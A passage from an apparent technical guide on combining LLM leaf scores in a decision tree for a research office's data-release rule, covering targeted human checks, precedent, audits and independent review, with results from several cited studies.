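Sometimes no single check can release a file under min/max. If two required leaves both score 0.85, confirming one leaves the minimum at 0.85, while confirming both raises it. Software that values one check at a time would not count the benefit of doing both. Such ties are common because LLM scores are often bunched. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) addresses the general problem of valuing several observations together.

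### What a check is worth

A check that always settles the case isn't necessarily the most valuable, because the files it releases still carry some risk. The value of information is the expected cost of the best decision now minus the expected cost after the check. At present, the best option for the example file is a full review, at a cost of 16. Under the independence rule, the expected costs after each check are:

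identifiers = 0.95 × 12 + 0.05 × 0 = 11.4
grouping = 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 16 = 10.9
consent = 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 16 = 12.4

The 12 is the cost of releasing a file with a 6% chance of being unfit, the 10 is the cost when the chance is 5%, and the 16 is the cost of a full review when the check doesn't settle the case. The identifier check therefore saves 4.6, the grouping check 5.1 and the consent check 3.6, before counting the officer's time. The grouping check saves slightly more than the identifier check because a release after it is a little safer. The difference is so small that the office should probably choose whichever of the two is quicker.

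Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, use a simpler measure that doesn't need the costs of mistakes. They study concept bottleneck models, which first detect named features in an input and then combine them into a prediction, much as a tree combines its leaves. For a leaf with truth score q, their measure is:

gain = q × (1 − q) × (root if yes − root if no)²

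The gain from checking a leaf is high when the leaf is both uncertain and important. Under the independence rule, the gain is 0.042 for identifiers, 0.018 for grouping and 0.005 for consent. When the reviewer has time for only a limited number of checks, the method picks the checks with the highest gains across all waiting cases, so one case may get two checks and another none.

The formula doesn't include the threshold, so it can rank the wrong check first. Under min/max it still puts identifiers first, with 0.034 against 0.016 for grouping, although a yes on identifiers can't release the file. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use a version without the square and divide it by the cost of the check. With that version, grouping comes first under both rules if all checks cost the same. After each answer, their software recalculates the root and chooses again,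 until the case leaves the review range or the budget runs out. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a similar loop.

Before asking the reviewer, the office can also calculate the chance that its decision would stay the same after the check. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) calls this the same-decision probability. Under the independence rule, the consent check would leave the root at 0.95 or 0.81, depending on the answer. Both values are above the release threshold of 0.80, so the office would release the file either way and has no reason to ask.

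If the office wanted certainty instead of a score above 0.92, the order of the checks would matter. Checking identifiers, then grouping, and then consent only if grouping fails takes 2.09 checks on average, compared with 2.33 if consent comes before grouping. For larger trees in which no leaf repeats, *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020) gives a method for finding a fixed order that requires at most eight times as much work as the best one. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) shows that finding the plan that requires the least work is #P-hard for arbitrary formulas, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist. With only a few leaves, software can try every order.

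### Tests of targeted checks

Choosing leaves by their uncertainty alone can still be much better than choosing at random. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tested this on a model that identifies birds from attributes such as the shape of the bill. Correcting the most uncertain attributes first halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 in random order. On images of skin conditions, choosing by the expected change in the prediction worked best.

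Skirzyński and colleagues tested targeted checks on a large AND. Their software decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, which requires 27 conditions to hold, one for each row, column and block. It had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided. For the rest, a simulated reviewer who was always right checked some of the conditions. "Work saved" is the share of boards decided minus the average share of conditions that the reviewer checked. These are the results for the standard model:

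| Conditions checked per uncertain board | Sharp images: decided | Sharp images: work saved | Blurred images: decided | Blurred images: work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 59% | 59% |
| Up to 1 | 82% | 81% | 65% | 63% |
| Up to 3 | 84% | 82% | 71% | 67% |
| All 27 | 89% | 75% | 89% | 67% |

On blurred images, up to three checks saved as much work as checking all 27 conditions. The differences on sharp images were within the margin of error. Even with all 27 conditions checked, three of the four model designs left 38% to 49% of the uncertain boards undecided, because they had learned an approximate formula from examples instead of applying an exact AND. The office wouldn't have this problem, since its software applies the release rule directly.

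In a second task, the benefit of correcting more features depended on the reviewer's accuracy. The same kind of model sorted cartoon robots into two types using seven features, and was right 84.5% of the time. Correcting at most one well-chosen feature per robot raised this to 91.8%, and correcting all the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points more. With a simulated expert who was right about each feature 80% of the time, one correction gave 88.6%, but correcting everything gave only 86.0%, because the expert also changed some correct answers to wrong ones.

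An LLM reviewer that was also right about 80% of the time achieved only 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections gave, compared with 42% for the simulated expert. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the feature that most often needed correcting. An office that wants a second model to check a leaf should measure the model's accuracy on that leaf, not its average accuracy.

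Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, simulated a reviewer who corrects an AI agent's least confident steps. Each task succeeded only if every step was right, so it was a plain AND, where the lowest score is a sensible place to look. The tasks came from Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, and AMEX, a set of tasks on mobile phones. These were the percentages of tasks that succeeded:

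| How the steps were chosen | Mind2Web: no checks | 1 check | 3 checks | AMEX: no checks | 1 check | 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 2.1 | 4.4 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 28.8 | 49.0 |
| Confidence stated after reasoning | 2.1 | 4.9 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 53.3 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 2.1 | 5.5 | 23.7 | 20.6 | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Perfect choice of wrong steps | 2.1 | 9.8 | 34.9 | 20.6 | 43.9 | 72.9 |

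With three checks, the method did about one point better than stated confidence, and the perfect choice did 11 to 18 points better than the method. Many wrong steps evidently had higher scores than right ones. The simulation also assumes that corrections are perfect and don't change what the agent does next.

### Putting the answer back into the tree

The simplest way to use the officer's answer is to replace the leaf's score with 1 or 0 and recalculate every node above it. The software should keep the original score, because the score and the officer's answer together form a labelled case for later recalibration. It should also have the LLM rejudge any other leaves that rely on the same evidence. For example, if the officer finds that a consent form belongs to another dataset, the data-use agreement in the same folder may be the wrong one too.

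The officer can be wrong, and *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) therefore lets a person enter a probability instead of a firm yes or no. Suppose the identifier leaf scores 0.95, the score is calibrated, and the officer says no. If the officer is right 95% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the LLM, the new score is

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.50

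The two judgements cancel out, so someone should look again. But an officer who can point to a column of phone numbers should enter a 0.

*Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAL, a system that builds graphs of legal arguments. LLMs in roles such as prosecutor and public defender write arguments for and against a claim. Each argument gets a score, and a formula combines the scores. Users can accept, reject, edit or add arguments, not only change a score. The software then recalculates the result and records who changed what.

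In the worked example, the question is whether a surgeon's remark to a nurse about having made a mistake is hearsay. A user adds the argument that US evidence rules exempt statements by the opposing party. The argument scores 0.58, which falls to 0.43 after an LLM prefers an opposing argument, and the answer remains "yes, hearsay". That may be right for the benchmark question, which covers only the general definition of hearsay. But it also means that the LLM weighs a person's correction like any other argument, whereas in the office's tree, a no on identifiers that is held with certainty always makes the root a no.

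Cao and colleagues did not test these corrections with users. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ACAL's accuracy on the hearsay questions was 74.5%, the same as an ordinary debate between models. ACAL sends claims that score between 0.49 and 0.51 to another LLM rather than a person. This second check raised accuracy from 72.8% to 74.5% in the full system, but lowered it from 64.9% to 62.8% in a version that did not compare opposing arguments.

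### Answers as precedent

If the officer rules that consent to "research use" covers publication, the software can add that ruling to the prompt for the consent leaf.

Zeng and colleagues built such a memory for AI agents, although its labels come from an LLM instead of a person. After each task, an LLM labels every step five times as helpful or unhelpful. The software stores the majority label with the step, its context and the judge's original confidence. When the judge scores a new step, its prompt includes the two most similar steps labelled helpful and the two most similar labelled unhelpful. On Mind2Web with GPT-5.4, this cut the ECE from 0.32 to 0.18 and raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.70. With only helpful examples, the ECE was 0.24, so the office should save refusals as well as approvals.

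Correct labels would have helped only a little more on Mind2Web, lowering the ECE from 0.176 to 0.169. On AMEX, they would have lowered it from 0.183 to 0.154.

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses human answers both as precedent and to calculate confidence. Cancer researchers need to know how many lines of therapy a patient has had. At each change of treatment, an LLM decides whether a new line began, and a patient's record is correct only if every decision is correct. The method, evidence-calibrated selection, groups similar changes and counts how clinicians have ruled on them.

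For example, suppose clinicians have reviewed eight changes of one kind and counted seven as new lines. The estimated rate of new lines is (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.80, so if the LLM says "new line" for another such change, the starting estimate of its error is 0.20. This counts as much as four reviewed cases. If clinicians have also checked six of the LLM's "new line" answers for this kind of change and overturned none, the estimate becomes

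error = (0 + 4 × 0.20) / (6 + 4) = 0.08

and the confidence is 0.92. The product of these confidences gives a score for the patient, and clinicians review the patients with the lowest scores.

Oni and colleagues simulated this with 136 myeloma patients whose records clinicians had already reviewed. To leave errors in the records of at most 5% of patients, reviewers would have had to check 44.6% of patients with their method, 62.2% with the LLM's stated confidence, 81.9% in random order and 29.8% with a perfect choice. The stated confidence helped little because 96% of the scores were 8 or more out of 10. All four methods used the same precedents, so the comparison measures only the effect of choosing patients, not the benefit of precedent.

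In practice, clinicians can't see the remaining error, so they have to estimate it. The method's estimate fell to 5% after reviews of 56% of patients, when the true error was already 2.1%. Stopping at that point is cautious, but it takes more reviews than needed to bring the true error down to 5%.

The method sends clinicians a patient's whole case, although the LLM's mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of change. Changes involving stem-cell transplants made up 9% of the decisions and 34% of the errors. Asking only about the error-prone kinds would probably save little time, because a clinician has to read the surrounding treatment history to judge any one change. The office's leaves are easier to check separately, since counting the people in each cell doesn't require reading the consent forms.

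Precedent can also spread a mistake. If the officer's ruling on "research use" is wrong, the error will be repeated in every later file with that wording, so the log should record which files relied on that ruling.

### Doubt that another answer cannot remove

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the LLM judge's uncertainty about what experts would say from real disagreement among the experts. More expert labels reduce only the first. The method treats the LLM's prediction as if it were a small number of expert labels and adds the real labels to it.

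Suppose the LLM predicts that 60% of lawyers would accept each of two consent wordings, and its prediction counts as much as five lawyers' labels. No lawyer has reviewed the first wording. Of the 45 lawyers who reviewed the second, 27 accepted it, so its estimate is also 60%. If five more lawyers accept each wording, the first estimate rises to 80% and the second only to 64%. The new labels are far more useful for the first wording, even though the two looked equally uncertain beforehand.

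Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Some pairs started with no labels and others with up to ten. Each method sent a tenth of the pairs for more labels, and Lail measured how much closer the estimates came to the real split of opinion. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by choosing by total uncertainty. The advantage disappeared when the methods could send fewer pairs.

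A much simpler rule, sending the officer the pairs with the fewest labels, removed 14.3 units. All the pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the LLM, so the number of labels was almost the only useful difference between them. The office could therefore start by counting labels and sending the officer the kinds of question that nobody has ruled on yet.

Stated confidence would be a poor substitute. In another experiment, Lail asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when it had no information about the weights. When the descriptions almost revealed the answer, its predictions were nearly perfect but its confidence was 15.

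Lail's method estimates how opinion divides, but the office has to decide whether to release a file. The office still needs a policy to settle disagreement about "research use", because sending each file to a different lawyer would produce different decisions on the same wording.

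## Errors that low-confidence routing misses

The privacy officer sees a file only if its root score falls in the review range, so a mistake that leaves the score high is not reviewed. Suppose the office's rule also requires an ethics board to approve data about children, but whoever built the tree forgot this condition. A file about schoolchildren then arrives without that approval. The LLM correctly answers the tree's three questions, scoring identifiers at 0.99, consent at 0.98 and grouping at 0.97, so the root score is high and the officer doesn't see the file.

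| Tree | Min/max rule | Independence rule | Decision with cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics leaf missing | 0.98 | 0.99 | release |
| Ethics leaf present, scoring 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | refuse |

Recalibrating the leaves would not help, because nothing is wrong with their scores.

A wrong operator can also move a file from one automatic decision to the other. A file that scores 0.98 for identifiers, 0.02 for consent and 0.99 for grouping qualifies through its grouping, and min/max should give it a root score of 0.98. If the tree joins consent and grouping with AND instead of OR, the root score is 0.02, and the software refuses the file without a review.

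Testing the root score on past files can expose such faults, but only if the sample includes files they affect. If one file in 200 is about children and lacks approval, a random sample of 149 files, which is enough to support a 2% error limit, has a 47% chance of containing no such file.

### Trees drafted by language models

Vernie and Grabmair measured how often LLM-drafted trees of the same law lead to different decisions. Nine models produced 90 trees, and 304 pairs of these shared enough structure to compare. About half of the pairs disagreed on at least one set of facts. Even among the pairs with the most shared structure, only 42% always gave the same result, so an office can't assume that two similar trees will reach the same decisions.

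One disagreement arose because Kimi K2.5's tree used an AND where it needed an OR. EU law on unfair contract terms covers terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. In the test case, a gym manager improvised a clause that capped the gym's liability for injuries at €500, and the gym could not prove that the customer had negotiated it. The tree required both that the gym had drafted the clause in advance and that it lacked proof of negotiation. Either condition is enough for a clause to count as not individually negotiated, so the tree wrongly cleared the improvised clause.

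The even split over the EU's AI Act, by contrast, arose because four trees exempted any categorisation of biometric data for law enforcement, while the other four required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. A lawyer has to choose between these readings.

Comparing trees can't reveal an error they all share. GLM-5.1 decided the gym case correctly, but its tree and Kimi's contained the same mistake. Both included advance drafting in the definition of a non-negotiated term, though the law gives it only as one example. The models also worked from the text of a single article, without the guidelines and case law a lawyer would consult.

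Models generally seem to be weak at identifying how rules interact. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) broke the content policies of large online platforms into 93 rules and 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another or determining whether it applies. Ten models that read both text and images received a policy and its list of rules, and had to name the relations. The best model had a macro-F1 (the F1 averaged over the types of relation) of 64.8 out of 100, and some models built for safety work scored below 7.

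When no written rule exists, a model may also invent a rule for combining the answers. Kovalerchuk and Fegley (2025), in *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination*, asked Perplexity AI, a search assistant that uses several LLMs, to help a research team decide whether to apply for a grant. It produced 20 sensible questions and grouped them under seven general ones. At first, a single "no" to a general question meant that nothing below it was considered. After the researchers objected, it proposed thresholds instead. A group would count as a "yes" if two of its three questions got a yes, and the overall answer would be "yes" if six of the seven groups did. It gave no reason for either threshold.

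When asked how to check a group's answer, it offered three rules and tried them on one set of replies, where all three said yes. On other replies they disagree:

| High impact? | Plan to share results? | Risks under control? | Majority | Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% | Impact essential, plus one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
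| yes | no | no | no | yes | no |

This was a single conversation with models that are now old, so it doesn't show how often LLMs do this. But the same choice arises in any tree that isn't based on a written rule, and a reasonable result on one example is little evidence that the chosen rule is right.

Even the correct combining rule can give the wrong result if the tree lacks a link. In *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, Muth and Margraf (2026) tested LLMs on IT-Grundschutz, a German information security standard. Under its maximum principle, a server inherits the highest protection need of any business process that depends on it. Ordinary code applied this principle, but the LLMs had to find the dependencies in the documents of a fictitious company. Germany's federal security office had already listed the company's 881 dependencies. The best model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, found 70%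 of them, and only 44% of the links it proposed were right. If the link to the most critical process is missing, the server gets too low a rating, and the calculation shows no sign of the error.

The LLMs also had to check whether the company met 3,497 security requirements. The most accurate model was right on 32%. The company fully met 82% of the requirements, so answering "yes" every time would have been far more accurate. Muth and Margraf found that the models could locate a relevant passage but not judge whether it proved that a measure was in place. Newer models may well do better. For the dependencies, Muth and Margraf recommend that an auditor confirm every link before the software uses it.

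### Expert approval of the tree

An expert who approves a diagram may overlook a wrong operator, but the same error is easy to spot in a concrete case. Kovalerchuk and Fegley therefore ask experts to decide combinations of answers. They phrase the conditions so that changing a no to a yes can never make the outcome worse, which lets one decision settle several combinations. The office's three leaves have eight combinations, and four questions to the privacy officer settle them all:

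| Question to the officer | Answer | Combinations settled |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and grouping, but names remain? | refuse | 4 |
| No names, but neither consent nor grouping? | refuse | 1 more |
| No names, consent only? | release | 2 |
| No names, grouping only? | release | 1 more |

A tree with AND instead of OR would fail the last two questions. In Kovalerchuk and Fegley's example, four answers settled 83 of the 128 combinations of seven conditions.

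These questions cover only the conditions already in the tree, so they can't reveal that the ethics board is missing from it. The officer should also be free to answer "it depends", which may reveal another condition. The officer should also decide some real files using only the written rule.

Vernie and Grabmair choose their cases from disagreements between trees, which an LLM turns into short stories for a lawyer to read. Ten provisions produced 148 stories, about 15 each, which is a manageable amount of reading. But when the trees share an error, they don't disagree, so no story is written about it. A tree can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. King and colleagues use an LLM to check whether sub-claims cover their parent claim, and such checks have a similar weakness because the checker may misread the rule in the same way as the drafter.

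### Confident mistakes on chains of exceptions

A correct tree can still fail if one leaf hides a complicated rule. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested LLMs on an invented law about spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is always exempt (D). As a formula:

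ready to fly = A OR (B AND NOT C) OR D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence therefore qualifies through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs. Opus answered 61 of 68 cases correctly. Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven failed cases ten more times, and Opus gave no correct answer in those 70 attempts. They call this failure exception chain collapse. All seven applicants were eligible, so a truth score from repeated sampling would have been 0 for each, the same score as a certain no.

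Telling Opus to consider every exemption separately reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four, but it caused 20 wrong acceptances, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

Newer models have mostly solved this test. GPT-5.4 got all 68 cases right in March, as did Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Opus 4.6 improved to 67 in April under the same model name, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. An office's error rate could therefore change even if the office doesn't change its prompts or its choice of model. Rerunning a fixed set of difficult cases every month would help the office notice.

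Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 more, harder cases about construction insurance. Three of four model set-ups got the same case wrong by approving a claim that fell into a gap between two clauses. The fourth, GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on, got every case right. Asking a second model would often have produced the same mistake.

Moving the logic into code removes one source of error, because the LLM answers A, B, C and D separately and the software applies the formula the same way every time. Simpson and colleagues' system matched the expected answer in all 225 cases of their main benchmark. This shows only that the system follows its rules, because the same hand-written rules defined the correct answers. The benchmark also supplied the facts in ready-made fields, so the system did not have to extract them from documents. Simpson and colleagues work for the company that makes the system.

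Their test on LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks, is more informative. On 949 cases, Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts and code applied the rule, which gave an accuracy of 94.8%. Sonnet alone reached 91.8%. Most of the benefit came from two tasks with several interacting conditions:

| Task | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Sonnet 4.6 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence is hearsay (47 cases) | 74.5% | 95.7% |
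| Whether a loan contract has a certain protective clause (27 cases) | 59.3% | 100% |
| Each of the other seven tasks | 85.5–100% | within 3 points of Sonnet alone |

Code can't prevent the remaining 49 errors. Simpson and colleagues explain that their guarantee covers only the execution of the rules. The system may still miss part of the source text or translate it wrongly, and the LLM may misread a fact. If the office's consent leaf has exceptions, it should become a small tree, but someone then has to check that tree too.

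### Questions that only look mechanical

Code can answer some leaves without an LLM, such as counting the people in each cell. But a code check returns exactly 0 or 1, so if the question needed judgement, its score shows no uncertainty that could trigger a review. For example, code can read a field called "consent obtained", but a research team may have filled it in without collecting valid forms.

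An office might ask an LLM which conditions code can settle and which need judgement. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested four models on this task, using 832 conditions from six sources and about 22,000 labels. On clear examples, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance for US brokers, kappa was only 0.20 to 0.50.

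No model reliably recognised questions that need judgement. On the regulatory text, GPT-4o called only 1% of the judgement questions checkable by code, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet and 37% for Llama 3.1. On the rules of an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o's share rose to 71%, the highest of the four. A newer reasoning model did worse than GPT-4o on both, with 41% and 92%. The figures for the agent are rough because they come from only 24 judgement questions, but the share rose for every model. Rhodes suggests that field names such as "customer_consent_logged" make these rules look mechanical.

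Rhodes then tried several ways to find the questions that code can safely settle:

- **Unanimity.** When all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulatory text, though this found only 21% of the checkable conditions. On the agent's rules they were right 83% of the time, when 67% of all the conditions were checkable anyway.
- **Agreement with another LLM.** Rhodes had a model write a check for each condition and compared its results with an LLM judge's. Good agreement on some cases predicted good agreement on new ones, but it was a poor guide to whether the condition was really checkable.
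- **Consistency.** Extracting the same facts five times separated the two kinds of question no better than chance, in a small test of 20 conditions.
- **Clearer instructions.** Detailed instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often on the regulatory text. But where they produced a new consensus, it was right only 58% of the time, compared with 89% for agreement that arose without them.

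Rhodes's own method tests the check. The software accepts a check only if it reads fields the agent can't write, responds when those fields change, and gives the same result after the record is reworded. On the agent's rules, this let through three judgement questions, compared with seven under unanimity. But it removed only 27% of the calls to an LLM judge, compared with 56% under unanimity, and the share of accepted conditions that were truly checkable was only slightly higher, at 85%.

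LLMs assigned most of the reference labels for the regulatory text, although the models disagreed to a similar extent on 53 rules that a person had sorted. Rhodes also studies systems that receive too many new rules for anyone to sort by hand. The research office has three leaves and a fixed rule, so the privacy officer can sort them once and avoid the problem.

### Mandatory review for some leaves

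Some decisions are important enough that a person should make them whatever the confidence score. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a support assistant at Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing centre that follows this principle. A set of 28 rules identifies why an answer failed, and an LLM judge reviews the diagnosis. The judge may overturn the diagnosis only when it came from one of seven kinds of rule, because there the judge can look for the evidence itself. Support staff must approve every reply to a support ticket and every change to the documentation, regardless of confidence.

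Jiang and colleagues also tried letting the judge overturn any diagnosis when its confidence was at least 0.8. On 45 test cases, the resulting diagnoses agreed with the experts 67% of the time, compared with 64% for the rules alone and 71% for the seven-rule policy. These results differ by at most three cases. But Jiang and colleagues noticed that the judge was often most confident when it already agreed with the rules, so its confidence could not change the diagnosis.

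The identifier leaf is the natural choice for mandatory review in the research office, because nobody can withdraw a name once it is published. Suppose 2% of the files the software would release still contain identifiers that the LLM missed. If each wrongful release costs 200, checking all of these files for identifiers saves 200 × 0.02 = 4 per file, before subtracting the cost of the officer's time. A full review costs 10, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than 40% as long as a full review. This assumes that the officer finds every identifier, but an officer who finds one in only 2% of files may start to skim.

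### Reviewer error and independent judgements

An officer who sees the LLM's verdict first may accept it without question, particularly under time pressure. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and an AI system each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides.

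Suppose the LLM is right on 90% of files, each reviewer is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The LLM and the first reviewer are both right on 72% of files and disagree on 26%, so the accuracy is

0.72 + 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.928

which is better than the LLM alone. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right 89.6% of the time. On six real datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, the method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a human majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

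The benefit depends on the LLM and the first reviewer making different errors. If the first reviewer also misjudges every file the LLM misjudges, both accept those errors, and accuracy is 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.88, worse than the LLM alone. This could easily happen if a misleading consent form fools them both.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the method with the usual practice of showing people the AI's advice. Across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, independent judgements were 4.5 points more accurate on average. The main reason was that people often ignored good advice. The picture changes when the AI is wrong:

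| When the first person and the AI disagree | Person sees the AI's advice | Independent second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right: final answer follows the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong: final answer rejects the AI | 80% | 47% |

Independent judgements were more accurate overall than judgements by people who were shown the AI's advice, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. But they were about 12 points less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, which matters because the office's main concern is a wrongful release. Most of the datasets involve images, online reviews or predictions about people, so the figures may not apply to LLM verdicts on paperwork.

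The office could instead release a file only if the LLM and the officer both approve it independently. With the accuracies above, it would release 2% of unfit files, compared with 7.2% if a second reviewer settles disagreements, but it would also hold back 28% of good files instead of 7.2%.

Showing people an explanation along with the AI's answer does not reliably make up for the loss of independence. Independent judgements were more accurate than judgements made with the answer and explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, and about equally accurate in two. They were less accurate in the other three, which all came from a task where people on their own did little better than guessing. An officer should therefore record an answer before looking at the leaf scores. All of these designs need at least one person for every case, so they suit audits, leaves with mandatory checks, and files that are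 already going to review, but not files that the office wants to decide automatically.

### Random audits of confident cases

Random spot checks, which Kiyani and colleagues use to adjust a threshold, can also reveal faults in the tree and in confident leaf scores. When Lu and colleagues built their benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labelled every case twice, and experts reviewed any case where the four labels differed. They also audited 300 randomly chosen cases with unanimous labels to look for mistakes that the models shared. If an audit of that size finds no errors, it is just enough to support a 1% error limit.

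The auditor should start from the written rule and the original file. Someone who only rechecks the leaves will confirm that the schoolchildren's file has no names and that its consent forms are in order, but will miss the ethics board because the tree has no leaf for it. The auditor also shouldn't know the software's decision. Where a release can't be undone, the audit should happen before publication, even if this delays the sampled files.

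Audits are slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the office releases 1,000 files a month, 1% of them wrongly, and audits 50 before publication. The chance that a month's audit includes at least one wrong file is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.39

and it takes six months to raise this to 95%. By then, about 57 wrong files would already be public. The office can shorten the delay by auditing more heavily after a change to the model or the rule, and whenever a new kind of dataset arrives.
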